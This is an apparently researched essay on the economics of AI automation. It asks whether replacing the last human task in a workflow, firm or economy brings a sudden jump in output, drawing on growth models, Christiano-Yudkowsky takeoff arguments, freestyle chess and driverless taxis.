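| First | 25 | 25 | 95% | 26.3 |
| Middle | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 |
| Last | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4.4 |

If each step is judged separately, a person should do the first two and AI the last, for a total of 35.4 minutes. But having AI do all three takes an expected 4 ÷ (0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9), or 15.6 minutes. Although the AI fails about three times in four, each failed attempt wastes only four minutes of the person's time.

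AI is bad at the middle step, and chaining it to the last step alone would take 14.8 minutes, compared with 10.4 minutes for the two separately. Giving the middle step to AI is worthwhile only because it connects the last step to the first, which saves 25 minutes of manual work. Improving AI at one step it does badly can therefore save time on a neighboring step it could already do well.

For the same reason, two jobs that contain the same steps can benefit very differently from AI. In another of the paper's examples, AI is fairly good at two of four steps. When those two are next to each other, AI does both and the total time falls from 28 minutes to about 24, but when a harder step separates them, it isn't worth using AI at all. In an earlier version of the paper, Demirer and colleagues contrast lecturing with tutoring. A lecturer can hand over a whole block of preparation, from background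 research to slides, while a tutor does the same kinds of work in short bursts between exchanges with a student.

#### Gains that come late

Demirer and colleagues then ask what happens as AI improves at everything. They write each step's chance of success as *q = αᵈ*, where *α* is the general quality of AI and *d* is how hard the step is for it. The middle and last steps from the table have difficulties of 11 and 1. For these two steps alone, doing both by hand is quickest when *α* is below 0.5, and takes 14 minutes. Between 0.5 and about 0.92, it is quickest to have AI do only the easy step. Above that, it is quickest to have AI do both.

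Their formulas imply that raising *α* from 0.5 to 0.92 saves less than four minutes, with the gains shrinking along the way, while raising it from 0.92 to 1 saves more than six. Another 0.01 of quality saves about 0.05 minutes just below the switch and about 1.3 minutes just above it. Demirer and colleagues call these switching points *reorganization thresholds* and prove that the return to better AI never falls there and generally jumps up. As in the consultant's case, the rate at which the total cost falls can jump, but the total cost itself doesn't.

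*Workflows and Automation* reaches a similar curve through a different mechanism. Doing one task often makes a worker better at related ones. For example, someone can edit a podcast transcript better after taking part in the conversation. Workers may therefore keep doing tasks that a machine could do, to stay good at the tasks it can't. Automating the first few tasks in a group of related tasks then adds little or nothing to output, while automating the rest adds more, because nobody needs the practice anymore.

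#### Evidence on chains

To test their model, Demirer and colleagues took the tasks in O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what each occupation involves. They matched each task with ratings of how much AI could help and with data from Anthropic's Economic Index on which tasks people actually use AI for. O\*NET doesn't record the order of tasks, so for business processes they used a framework in which practitioners had written down the usual order, and for whole occupations they had a language model generate it.

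In both datasets, the steps done by AI were consecutive far more often than chance would produce. Among similar steps in different workflows, AI was more likely to do those whose neighboring steps it was already doing. Among workflows with the same share of steps suited to AI, those where the suitable steps were more scattered used AI for fewer of them.

These patterns fit the model, but they are correlations and could have other causes. For example, a company that buys software for one stage of a process may simply use it for the next stage too. The data also record where people use AI rather than how much time or money it saves. They support the idea that neighboring steps affect each other, but they do not show whether the savings rise steeply at a threshold.

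The assumption most likely to fail is that checking the whole chain at the end takes no longer than checking the last step alone. A polished report can hide a bad dataset, and finding the error may mean rechecking every step. In the three-step example, the chain stays worthwhile until the final check takes about nine minutes instead of four. The researchers say their mechanism still works if longer chains take somewhat longer to check, as long as the extra checking takes less time than doing the added step separately. A late, steep gain is therefore most likely in work where mistakes are easy to see at the end.

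### Why firms may stop partway

Some economists who study bottlenecks are fairly optimistic about partial automation. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans discusses a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that once AI does 90% of a job, everyone will work on the other 10%. For instance, a lawyer who no longer reviews routine documents can spend longer on a client's strategy. If the service gets better and cheaper, more people may buy it, but if demand doesn't grow, there may be less legal work and fewer lawyers.

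Gans suggests that removing a bookkeeping clerk's routine work would leave exceptions, problem-solving and conversations with clients. Fewer people could do that job, so pay might rise while employment fell. An employer who still needed someone to handle the exceptions might then pay much more than a tenth of the old salary for the last tenth of the work.

On the other hand, automating one task can cut labor costs by more than that task's share of working time. Demirer and colleagues assume that a worker's pay reflects every skill a job requires, even during hours when the worker uses only one. Suppose a job has two one-hour tasks, each requiring a skill that adds $20 to the hourly wage, and handoffs would take too long to split the job between two people. The employer pays $40 an hour for two hours, or $80. If AI takes over one task, the remaining hour requires only one skill and costs $20.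 Automating half the job therefore saves three-quarters of the labor cost, once the employer can hire for the narrower role.

#### The cost of the last few percentage points

Full automation may be too expensive even where it would be useful. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, studied this in computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. They chose it because there is plenty of data on how accuracy improves with more training data, more computing power and larger models.

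Each extra unit of these inputs helps less than the one before. Suppose the error rate falls with the cube root of the amount of data. Halving the error rate then takes eight times as much data, and cutting it from 10% to 1% takes a thousand times as much. A firm should stop improving the system when the next gain in accuracy costs more than the labor it saves, which may be well before the system can work without people.

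To find where that point lies, Li and colleagues identified 420 computer vision tasks in 263 occupations. They surveyed 3,778 workers and other experts about how accurate a system would have to be at each task. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to break the tasks into visual subtasks and count the categories a system would have to tell apart, and people checked the results. They took the cost of accuracy from their own training experiments, and wages, employment and firm sizes from official statistics.

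They then used entropy, a measure of uncertainty, to convert accuracy into working time. An inspector who sorts parts into eight equally likely types faces three bits of uncertainty, because three yes-or-no questions are enough to identify the type. If software narrows the choice to two types, one bit remains. If the inspector's time is proportional to the uncertainty, the software saves two-thirds of that time, even though the inspector still has to finish sorting every part.

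For individual firms, the researchers found that AI was worth using for work that accounts for about 11% of the pay for these vision tasks. Most of the saving came from partial automation. Firms could often justify replacing a large part of the labor in simple tasks with few subtasks, while limited help from AI made more sense for complex ones. When many firms could share one system and spread its development cost, much more work was worth automating, and the best systems did most of each task they took on.

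This is good evidence that stopping partway can be the cheapest choice and need not be a brief stage on the way to full automation. But it is mainly evidence about the cost of *C*, not the shape of *f*. A firm may stop at 90% because the last 10% is expensive, even if that 10% would be worth a great deal. The calculation also counts a saving for each part of a worker's time that AI frees, but a firm with one inspector may not be able to cut a third of the job. It therefore leaves out some of the lumpiness that could produce a threshold.

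The cost estimates may also become outdated, because they come from training specialized vision systems. A general model that is already accurate enough would spare each firm most of that expense. Li and colleagues expect their reasoning to apply to language models too, since those also show diminishing returns. But if one developer pays for the last few percentage points of accuracy for thousands of customers, many firms could find full automation affordable at about the same time.

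### Horses and the early tractor

The farm tractor is a historical comparison, with horses in the place of the workers. Early tractors could pull a plow, but they couldn't weed between rows of growing crops such as corn and cotton without crushing the plants. A corn farmer who bought one still had to keep horses for weeding and feed them all year. Manufacturers later developed general-purpose tractors that could do both jobs. The best known was International Harvester's Farmall, introduced in 1924.

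*Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology* (Gross, 2018) distinguishes how many farms used tractors from how many uses each tractor had. Tractors spread rapidly in the narrow uses that suited the early machines, but not far beyond them until the technology became more general.

The early tractor fits the idea that a missing task can hold down the value of the others. It couldn't cultivate between rows of corn, so it only partly replaced horses on a corn farm. Adding that ability was worth more to a corn farmer than the labor of cultivation, because it also removed a reason to keep horses. The tractor was still valuable without it. Wheat doesn't need cultivation between rows, so the same machine could do much more of a wheat farmer's yearly work and came close to fully replacing horses there.

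That variety is one reason the country didn't switch to tractors suddenly. The share of farms with a tractor took at least 35 years to rise from 10% to 90%. In *Reshaping the Landscape*, Olmstead and Rhode studied the change between 1910 and 1960 and concluded that it was much faster than historians had generally thought. They treated it as a problem of when to replace capital. A farmer with healthy horses has already paid for them, so a new tractor has to cost less than feeding and looking after them. Once the horses grow old, the tractor only has to cost less than a new team. Olmstead and Rhode argue that this makes the long period in which farms used both horses and tractors less puzzling.

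Farms with several horses could also replace them in stages, selling some once a tractor took over the plowing and keeping enough for cultivation, just as a company with ten bookkeepers can keep one or two.

The tractor is weaker evidence about the effects of steady improvement in capability, because the general-purpose models were new designs. Gross explains the order of events by modeling developers as choosing between improving a machine for particular uses and making it more general. Horse-drawn cultivation may have ended when it did partly because manufacturers saw how much the missing task was worth and set out to mechanize it.

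## What changes when the last person leaves a process

A corn farmer who kept horses for a single task had to feed them all year. Keeping a person for a single step of a process also costs money, and it can slow the process down, because the slow human step holds up the fast ones. Removing the last person might therefore speed up the process much more than removing any of the others did.

### Amdahl's law

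Computer engineers have a formula for this. *Amdahl's law*, which takes its name from the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the speed of a program when only part of it can run faster. Suppose people need 100 hours for some process, and machines then take over a share *p* of the work and do it *k* times as fast. The people still need *1 − p* of the original time and the machines need *p/k* of it, so

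*speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/k)*

| Share of work done by machines | Machines 10 times as fast | 100 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 |
| 99.9% | 9.9 | 91 | 500 |
| 100% | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |

If machines are 100 times as fast as people, automating the last 1% of the work doubles the speed, although partial automation had already made the process 50 times as fast. If machines are only ten times as fast, the last 1% adds about 9%, and if they are 1,000 times as fast, it multiplies the speed by eleven. So the size of the final jump depends on how much faster machines are than people at the rest of the work by the time they can do the last task.

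The "most important century" forecasts on the blog Cold Takes depend on this last stage of automation. In them, people can keep only a few tasks, because otherwise the human steps would slow everything down.

Automating the last percentage point of a process is worth more than automating the others only if someone has a use for the extra speed, for example because the firm can sell everything it produces. If a process takes people 100 hours and machines are 100 times as fast, every percentage point of automation saves 0.99 hours. A firm with a fixed number of invoices therefore gets 90% of its time savings from automating the first 90% of the work. A customer who used to wait 100 hours now waits about two with 99% automation and one with full automation, and may not care about the difference.

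### Whether the other workers can move

When a firm automates only some of its tasks, its output rises only if the workers this frees up can help with the remaining tasks. Suppose each of a firm's orders goes through ten tasks, and each task takes a person an hour. Ten employees do one task each, so the firm completes one order an hour. A machine for any of these tasks can handle 100 orders an hour.

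When machines take over five tasks, the five people who did them can join the other five, so two people work on each remaining task and the firm completes two orders an hour. With nine tasks automated, all ten people work on the last one, and output is ten orders an hour. Automating that task too raises output to 100 orders an hour.

Now suppose each task requires a different license, so workers can't switch tasks. With nine tasks automated, one person still does the tenth at one order an hour, so output is the same as before the firm bought any machines. It rises a hundredfold when the last task is automated.

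Even in this extreme case, partial automation can be valuable. The firm can lay off nine of its ten employees, so it gets 90% of the wage savings before output rises. Partial automation is nearly worthless only when the firm can neither use the freed time nor stop paying for it, as with the small firm that has one bookkeeper.

Most workplaces are somewhere in between, since some people can retrain and others can't. How quickly AI improves may matter. If machines take over nine of ten tasks over twenty years, many of the workers can learn the tenth, but if this happens in two years, few will be ready, and more of the gain in output will come when machines take over the last task.

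### Was the last person really holding things back?

The table above assumes that a machine either can't do a piece of work at all or does it *k* times as fast as a person. Christiano objected to this kind of reasoning in *Takeoff Speeds*. He thought that by the time people leave a process completely, they will have been improving its output only modestly, so their departure won't suddenly remove a sharp bottleneck.

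Machines usually get better at the last task gradually, as they do at the others. Suppose machines do 99% of the work in a process at 100 times human speed. If a machine does the last 1% only as fast as a person, replacing the person leaves the overall speed-up at about 50. The speed-up rises to about 67 if the machine does that task at twice human speed, 92 at ten times, and 100 at 100 times. The speed-up therefore doubles gradually as the machine improves, and would double suddenly only if the machine's capability at that task jumped.

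One problem with this answer is that software often works far faster than humans from the start. An AI that drafts a contract in a minute never went through a stage of taking three hours. Only its accuracy improves gradually. The firm's speed could then jump on the day it trusts the AI with the last step. But a firm that knows the error rate and is free to choose will hand over that step as soon as doing so pays, so its profit doesn't jump when its speed does, as when the consultant's firm rented its first two machines.

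The argument is weaker where firms can't choose freely. If the law requires a human signature, the AI may be much better than the person for years before the rule changes, and the accumulated benefit then arrives at once. Christiano accepted a similar exception in 2021. He thought a "hard takeoff", a very rapid transition to powerful AI, was very likely if, for reasons unrelated to AI's capability, people refused or were unable to use it to speed up AI research, and then one day became willing.

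#### Adding human and AI output

In the same exchange, Christiano offered a simpler model. In a given field, let *x* be what people produce and *y* what AI produces. Total output is *x + y*, and *y* grows faster. The total grows at about the human rate while *y* is small and at about the AI rate once *y* is large. The slope changes fairly quickly around the point where *x* and *y* are equal.

Suppose people produce 100 units a year, growing by 3% a year, and AI produces one unit, doubling every year. Total output grows by 4% in the first year. AI output catches up with human output in about seven years, when the total is growing by 52% a year. The growth rate then approaches 100%, but total output never jumps, and anyone who tracked AI output separately could have predicted the crossing years in advance. Christiano thought one could estimate the time left before takeoff from how long AI's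 impact takes to double at the crossing, which he expected to be about a year rather than weeks.

However, adding human and AI output treats people and AI as substitutes, so nothing the AI produces has to wait for a person. Yudkowsky asked Christiano what would happen if AI sped up every part of research except the journal editors. Christiano replied that he meant overall output, after any bottlenecks, and that his prediction would be wrong if a human gatekeeper ever came to dominate. This answer is consistent, but it moves the difficulty to measuring *y*. If AI's work is useless until an editor approves it, *y* could be small for a long time and then rise sharply once the editor is gone.

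#### Horses and Go

Yudkowsky thought the argument about full automation had little to do with his own view. He also called it a poor description of how automobiles stopped needing horses, or how Go programs stopped needing people.

He has a point about the process. Carmakers built a horseless machine that competed with horse-drawn vehicles. They didn't gradually reduce the horse's role in an existing vehicle. AlphaGo likewise chose its own moves in matches, rather than advising a human player who gradually became unnecessary. In such cases no last worker leaves, and the important questions are when the new process overtakes the old one and how quickly users switch.

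That switch can still be gradual. American farms used horses and tractors side by side for decades, even though tractors needed no horses. Go supports Yudkowsky's view better, because playing strength rose abruptly. Christiano suspected that the rise would look ordinary after accounting for the change from single programmers to a large team at DeepMind. He agreed that it is easier to improve a technology when people have spent little on it. But he expected AI developers to be spending heavily on every relevant technology well before the end, leaving fewer neglected areas where a jump like AlphaGo's could occur.

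### From complements to substitutes

Growiec gave the difference between partial and full automation a mathematical form. A task consists of two sub-tasks, and both are necessary. Within a sub-task, people and machines can replace each other, but more of one sub-task can't easily make up for less of the other. Economists call this a nested production function, because one formula sits inside another. Simplified and with equal weights, it is

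*T = (½T₁^ε + ½T₂^ε)^(1/ε)*

Here *T₁* and *T₂* are the amounts of the two sub-tasks, each the sum of what people and machines contribute. The *elasticity of substitution* between the sub-tasks is 1 ÷ (1 − *ε*). Because *ε* is negative, this is below one, which means that more of one sub-task can't easily make up for less of the other.

Suppose a law firm has 100 people and two sub-tasks, drafting documents and meeting clients. Each person can do one unit of either sub-task in an hour. Each machine can do one unit of drafting in an hour but can't meet clients. Let *ε* be −1, which makes the elasticity one half. Without machines, the firm puts 50 people on each sub-task and produces 50 units.

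The first 100 machines take over the drafting while people move to meeting clients, and output doubles to 100. Machines and people are substitutes at this stage. After that, everyone is already with clients, so extra machines only add drafting, which makes people scarcer relative to drafts and therefore more valuable. With 1,000 machines, the firm produces 182 units, and another worker would add 1.65 units an hour, up from 0.5 at the start. If workers earn what they add, they now get 91% of the firm's income. But output can never exceed 200, however many machines the firm buys.

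Suppose instead that machines could also meet clients, at a quarter of a person's rate. The firm would start using them for this once it had 200 machines. After that, each extra machine would add 0.22 units, no matter how many it already had. Wages would stop rising at 0.89, and workers' share of income would fall toward zero.

In this example, the elasticity of substitution between people and machines jumps from one half to infinity at 200 machines. Growiec calls the switching points "kinks", but output doesn't jump there, and an extra machine adds 0.22 units both just before and just after the switch. Wages stop rising but don't drop, and the workers' share of income, which had been growing, starts to decline.

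A real leap requires something more. Suppose the firm already has 1,000 machines when they suddenly become able to meet clients at a quarter of a person's rate. Output would rise at once from 182 to 311 and wages would fall by almost half. But if the machines' skill with clients improves gradually, so do the results:

| A machine's output in client meetings (person = 1) | Firm's output | Hourly wage |
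|---|---|---|
| 0 | 182 | 1.65 |
| 0.01 | 182 | 1.65 |
| 0.05 | 200 | 1.34 |
| 0.10 | 231 | 1.15 |
| 0.25 | 311 | 0.89 |
| 1.00 | 550 | 0.50 |

The machines become worth using with clients when each does 1% as much as a person, because the firm has so many machines and so little use for more drafts. By the time a machine equals a person, output has already tripled. This supports Christiano's view that the change is spread out, but only if large amounts of poor work can replace good work. That may not be true of client meetings, in which case the machines would become worth using with clients only when they were much closer to human quality.

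Growiec also considers the case where people and machines are imperfect substitutes within each sub-task. The sharp switches then become smooth transitions, and wages keep rising even with full automation, though more slowly than output. With an elasticity of substitution of 5 within sub-tasks, wages eventually grow a fifth as fast as output. Growiec assumes that workers can move freely between sub-tasks, but notes that partial automation can also cause unemployment if some people lack the skills for the remaining work.

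The paper's examples are less convincing than its mathematics. Growiec contrasts Kodak, which employed nearly 145,300 people at its peak, with Instagram, which began with a team of fifteen, and treats this as a move from partial to full automation. But Instagram's users already owned phones, which other companies' workers had designed and built. Growiec also says Amazon put books into people's hands without any human input, which overlooks the warehouse workers and delivery drivers.

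For growth, full and partial automation differ mainly in the long run. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which uses a related model, concludes that growth could become at least ten times as fast only with full automation, because output would then keep pace with computing power. With partial automation, long-run growth still depends on making people more productive at the tasks only they can do. Growth need not speed up suddenly. If the law firm's machines can meet clients at a quarter of a person's rate and their number grows by 40% a year, output grows by 13% a year when there are 200 machines, 29% at 1,000 and 38% at 10,000.

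### Hanson's jump in the growth rate

An older model, usually dated to 2001, does have a sudden change in growth. In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, Hanson started from a standard formula in which output depends on technology, labor, computers and other capital. At first, computers are too expensive to do human jobs, but their price keeps falling until it becomes worthwhile to build machines that can do any job a person can.

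The growth rate in the model is

*growth = (technology growth + a × population growth + c × fall in computer prices) ÷ (1 − b − c)*

The letters *a*, *b* and *c* are the weights of human labor, other capital and computers. Hanson set them at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.02. Technology improves by 1% a year, population grows by 1.5%, and computer prices halve every two years, a continuous decline of about 35% a year. The economy grows by 4.3% a year.

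When machines can do human jobs, the labor weight of 0.25 moves from *a* to *c*. That quarter of the formula had depended on slow population growth and now depends on rapidly falling computer prices. Growth rises to 45% a year, and the economy doubles every 18 months instead of every 16 years.

In this model, the growth rate of output jumps, but its level doesn't. Wages had been rising along with output per person, by nearly 3% a year. Once the machines arrive, wages fall steadily rather than all at once, halving every two years, because workers now compete with machines whose price is falling that fast.

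Hanson then tried leaving some jobs to people, perhaps because customers like being served by a human. If a fifth of labor's weight stays with people, the economy doubles every 27 months, so growth is about 31% a year instead of 45%, which preserves most of the acceleration. In Growiec's model, by contrast, a single sub-task that only people can do eventually stops growth completely, unless people become more numerous or more productive. The results differ because Hanson's formula sets the elasticity of substitution at one, which lets ever more machine work make up for scarce human work. It can't in Growiec's model, where the elasticity between sub-tasks is below one. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of such arguments, reports that standard growth models generally predict explosive growth once AI can effectively do most or all economic tasks. Whether "most" is enough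 depends largely on the elasticity of substitution.

Hanson also thought it unrealistic for machines to become able to do every job at once. In a second version, he ranked all jobs by people's advantage over computers, from smallest to largest. Machines take the jobs at the bottom of the ranking first and move up as they get cheaper. The weights in the growth formula then shift gradually, so growth no longer changes suddenly. The transition can still be fast. If people's advantage is three times as large three-quarters of the way up the ranking as it is a quarter of the way up, machines could go from doing 25% of job types to 75% in four years. That requires computer prices to halve every two years and output per person to grow by an average of 22% a year during the transition.

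He found a much sharper threshold when he assumed that technology improves with experience, so that producing more now makes later production cheaper. Shifting just 4% of labor's weight to machines then cut the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and a tiny further shift made growth accelerate without end. This threshold comes near the start of automation, when people still do almost all the work. It depends on precise guesses about how quickly experience lowers costs. When technology improved at a fixed rate instead, the same 4% shift cut the doubling time only to 14 years. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that any threshold must come at the last human task.

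### Chess teams

We can use chess to measure what people add to a machine just before they stop being useful. In *freestyle* chess, players may consult as many computer programs as they like, but a person has the final say on each move. People often call a team of humans and programs a *centaur*. The PAL Group of Abu Dhabi and a German chess magazine ran eight freestyle tournaments between 2005 and 2008.

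By then, the best chess programs were already stronger than any person. AI Impacts dates this to 2006, when the program Rybka 1.2 was rated 2902. The highest rating any person had reached was Garry Kasparov's 2851. Freestyle teams of people and programs still did better than programs playing alone, so people remained useful after machines surpassed them.

Human-computer teams played better chess than programs alone. *Human and Computer Preferences at Chess* (Regan, Biswas and Zhou, 2014) used a strong program to judge every move in three tournament finals from 2007 and 2008, and converted the quality of play into ratings. The teams were rated 3106, and leading programs of the same period 2985. A side rated 121 points higher should score about 67% of the points.

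That gap may overstate the teams' lead. The programs tended to play much longer games, and when the researchers ignored everything after move 60, the programs' rating rose to 3056 while the teams' barely changed. This left the teams ahead by 56 points, which corresponds to an expected score of about 58%, and the margins of error slightly overlapped. A separate analysis, *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, found that the result also depends on the measure. Of the 100 performances that agreed most often with a later program's choice of move, 85 were by freestyle teams, but the teams' mistakes were slightly larger on average than the programs'.

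In 2013, leading programs playing alone reached a rating of 3083, close to that of the earlier teams. Regan and colleagues concluded that the teams' advantage had not lasted. But the figures show only that programs needed about five years to catch up with teams that had used older programs. A team with the 2013 programs might still have been a little better than those programs alone, but there had been no freestyle events of comparable standard since 2008 to test this.

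Some players thought people were useful for much longer. In ChessBase's *Talking modern correspondence chess*, a tournament player claims that a centaur was still the strongest player in the world after DeepMind introduced AlphaZero in 2017. Correspondence players have days to think about a move, which gives a person more opportunity to direct the program's search. But the player making the claim doesn't play correspondence chess, and part of the claimed advantage comes from databases of openings and endgames, which a program could also use. Programs have also continued to improve. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess*, the best one had a rating of 3558 in July 2020, though on a different rating list.

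So chess fits Christiano's description quite well. People kept improving the machines' play modestly for at least a year or two after the machines had overtaken them, and the ratings show no sign of a jump when people left. But the person in a freestyle team was only advising a program that could already play without them. The ratings also measure only the quality of play. A program without a partner can play thousands of games a day, so for someone who wanted many good games, removing the person would have been worth far more than the ratings suggest.

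### Taxis without drivers

When a taxi company tests self-driving cars, its *safety driver*, an employee who sits behind the wheel and takes over if something goes wrong, may do almost none of the driving. The company still has to pay the driver for every hour, and it can't put the same person in two cars at once.

In an invented example, a taxi earns $30 an hour in fares and costs $15 an hour to run, and a safety driver costs another $25, so the company loses $10 an hour. Better software may make the ride safer and smoother, but it can't remove this loss as long as every car has a driver. Without the driver, the company makes $15 an hour.

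This looks like the clearest payoff threshold so far, but the threshold isn't at the departure of the last person. Suppose the drivers leave the cars and work in an office, where they help any car that gets stuck:

| Cars per person | Profit per car, per hour |
|---|---|
| 1 | −$10.00 |
| 2 | $2.50 |
| 5 | $10.00 |
| 20 | $13.75 |
| No person needed | $15.00 |

Half of the $25 saving comes when one person can look after two cars. Once each remote worker covers 20 cars, replacing the remote workers entirely adds only $1.25. Like the company with ten bookkeepers, a taxi company with many cars can save most of the wages long before it can do without people.

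The size of the jump also depends on how long the company waits to remove the safety drivers. If it removes them as soon as the harm they prevent falls to $25 an hour, the same as their wages, it saves nothing overall at that moment. But a cautious company or regulator will probably wait longer, because crashes can kill people and serious ones are so rare that measuring how often they happen takes a great deal of driving. If the drivers are preventing only $2 of harm an hour by the time they leave, the net gain is $23 an hour from the first day, even though the software didn't change that week. Christiano assumes people leave when they stop being worth their cost, but safety rules often keep them longer, for good reasons.

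Removing the driver takes much longer across the taxi industry than in a single car. Waymo opened a service without safety drivers to the public in Phoenix in October 2020. Years later, Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* still described the technology as basically working but years away from most taxis being driverless, since it takes time to build factories and get regulatory approval. Yudkowsky had argued in 2021 that even an AI able to drive could not put cars on the road if officials refused. The number of rides is therefore a poor measure of whether the threshold has been crossed, because it also depends on how many cars a company can build and how many cities let it in. It can keep rising for years after the one-time saving on drivers.

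## How unautomated work limits gains across the whole economy

If software could do all the bookkeeping in the United States at almost no cost, a small firm with one bookkeeper would save a salary, but the country would gain much less in proportion. The 1.6 million bookkeeping clerks in the US together earn roughly $80 billion a year, or about 0.3% of US output. Fully replacing one occupation may just move the bottleneck to another, because firms would still need people to sell, build, repair and deliver things. A builder with free bookkeeping, for example, would still need more bricks laid to put up more houses.

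### A formula for an economy of tasks

Economists often describe an economy as a set of tasks that together produce its output. With *n* equally important tasks, the formula is

*Y = [(Y₁^(−ρ) + … + Yₙ^(−ρ)) ÷ n]^(−1/ρ), where ρ = (1 − σ) ÷ σ*

Here *Y* is total output, each *Yᵢ* is the amount of one task, and *σ* is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which is again below one.

The formula is simplest when *σ* is 0.5, because *ρ* is then 1 and *1/Y* is the average of all the *1/Yᵢ*. With ten tasks and one unit of each, output is 1. If machines make nine of the tasks unlimited, nine of the ten *1/Yᵢ* terms fall to zero. The average is then 0.1, so output is 10, and no further improvement in those nine tasks can raise it.

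This assumes that the people who used to do the nine tasks now do nothing. If they all move to the tenth task and are equally good at it, there are ten units of it instead of one, and output is 100.

The same steps work for any *σ*. Let *s* be the share of all spending that goes to the tasks that become free. Their terms vanish from the formula, which multiplies output by *(1 − s)^(−1/ρ)*. Workers who move also multiply the amount of each remaining task by *1 ÷ (1 − s)*. So

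*gain if workers stay put = (1 − s)^(−σ/(1−σ))*

*gain if workers move = (1 − s)^(−1/(1−σ))*

The second formula treats labor as the only input. This is how many times larger output becomes:

| Share of tasks that become free | *σ* = 0.3, stay | *σ* = 0.3, move | *σ* = 0.5, stay | *σ* = 0.5, move | *σ* = 0.75, stay | *σ* = 0.75, move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.05 | 1.16 | 1.11 | 1.23 | 1.37 | 1.52 |
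| 50% | 1.3 | 2.7 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 27 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 99% | 7.2 | 720 | 100 | 10,000 | 1 million | 100 million |

Unlimited free labor in nine-tenths of the economy could therefore make it less than three times as large or 10,000 times as large, depending on *σ* and whether workers can change jobs, and nobody knows either very well. The premise that partial automation is worth little is roughly right if *σ* is low and workers can't change jobs, but badly wrong otherwise.

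Jones and Tonetti (2026) apply the first formula to the United States in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* Software accounts for about 2% of the economy, so unlimited free software would raise output by 2% if *σ* is 0.5, and by less than 1% if it is 0.3. If AI does all cognitive work, which they take to be half of labor's income and a third of the economy, output rises by less than 20% with *σ* at 0.3. Their January slides used 0.5, which gave 50%.

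Both results assume that the replaced workers stay idle. If they instead moved into the remaining jobs and did them as well as the people already there, the number of workers in those jobs would double. By the same formula, output would then rise by about 48% when *σ* is 0.3 and double when *σ* is 0.5.

### What the final tasks are worth

The bottleneck formula implies that automating the final tasks is extremely valuable, although economists usually cite bottlenecks to explain why AI will have modest effects. With ten tasks, *σ* at 0.5 and workers who move to the remaining tasks, automating the first task raises output from 1 to 1.23, and automating the ninth raises it from 25 to 100.

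Those figures assume machines can do unlimited work. If machines instead supply 100 units of each task they take over, output is about 53 with nine tasks automated and 100 with all ten, so automating the last task nearly doubles output. If workers can't move between tasks, automating the last one raises output from 9 to 100, the same result Amdahl's law gives for a single process.

Holden Karnofsky, who writes Cold Takes and expects advanced AI to speed up growth enormously, has acknowledged that automating "almost everything" could be very different from automating everything. The table supports this. If *σ* is 0.3 and workers don't move into the unautomated work, automating 99% of the economy makes it about seven times as large, while automating all of it removes the limit that human work places on its size.

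However, when AI automates the last task in one job, many tasks in other jobs usually remain. Once AI can call the bookkeeper's client, one firm saves a salary, but the automated share of the economy barely changes. An economy-wide jump in value requires AI to automate the remaining tasks in most occupations at around the same time.

### Seventy years of automation

Jones and Tonetti tried to measure how much automation has contributed to growth so far. In their model, either people or machines can do each task, and firms choose whichever is cheaper. As with the consultant's first machines, the gain comes after the switch, not from the switch itself, because machines keep improving faster than people do.

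They looked at *total factor productivity*, the part of output growth that remains after counting the growth in labor and capital. In their model it has two sources:

*productivity growth = baseline + capital's share of income × (machine improvement − human improvement)*

The baseline covers people getting better at their tasks and anything else that raises productivity everywhere. The data come from official statistics on US private business from 1950 to 2023, on agriculture from 1950 to 2021, and on computers, motor vehicles, retail and software from 1987 to 2017.

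No official source records which tasks machines do, so Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list the essential tasks in each sector and estimate how automated each one was at different dates. They call this a "heroic measurement". By these estimates, machines did about a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023, taking over about 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year.

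They also assumed that newly automated tasks use at least as much labor as the average remaining task. They justified this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find hard, such as long calculations, tend to be easy for machines, while tasks people find easy, such as walking, tend to be hard for machines.

Their measure of workers' productivity in private business grew by 2.3% a year. With *σ* at 0.3, crowding workers into fewer tasks accounts for about 2.4 percentage points of this (1.7 ÷ 0.7), which leaves baseline growth of at most −0.1% a year. Total factor productivity grew by 1.2% a year and capital received 35% of income, so machines must have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people.

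In a counterfactual where machines kept improving but took over no new tasks after 1950, at least 87% of the productivity growth would have disappeared. The tasks machines already did would have become so cheap that cutting their cost further would have added little to productivity.

These results depend heavily on ChatGPT's history of automation. If automation actually happened half as fast, the minimum gap between machine and human improvement falls from 3.6 points to 0.1, and the case for automation as the main source of growth loses most of its support. The choice of *σ* matters less, but setting it to 0.1 still lowers the minimum share of growth lost by freezing automation from 87% to 57%.

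### Why growth accelerates slowly

US income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, without speeding up. In the model, this is possible even if machines already do 81% of tasks, because growth depends on the percentage of the *remaining* tasks that machines take over each year, and this has been fairly steady.

At 1.7% a year, machines would take about 38 years to go from doing 81% of tasks to 90%, and another 135 years to reach 99%. Going from 90% to 99% would make workers about 27 times as productive when *σ* is 0.3, but over 135 years that adds only about 2.4% a year. If it took ten years instead, it could add nearly 40% a year, provided there were enough machines to do the work. In this model, then, growth jumps only if the pace of automation jumps, not when automation reaches a particular share of tasks.

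The pace does pick up in their forecasts, because automation makes the economy richer, a richer economy spends more on research, and research improves the machines. The process is slow because new ideas get harder to find and only people can do some research tasks.

If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, income per person in 2060 is only 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant, according to the March 2026 draft. The May slides *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) show slightly larger gains. If machines throughout the economy instead improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth reaches 13% a year by 2040 in the slides, compared with just under 10% in the March draft.

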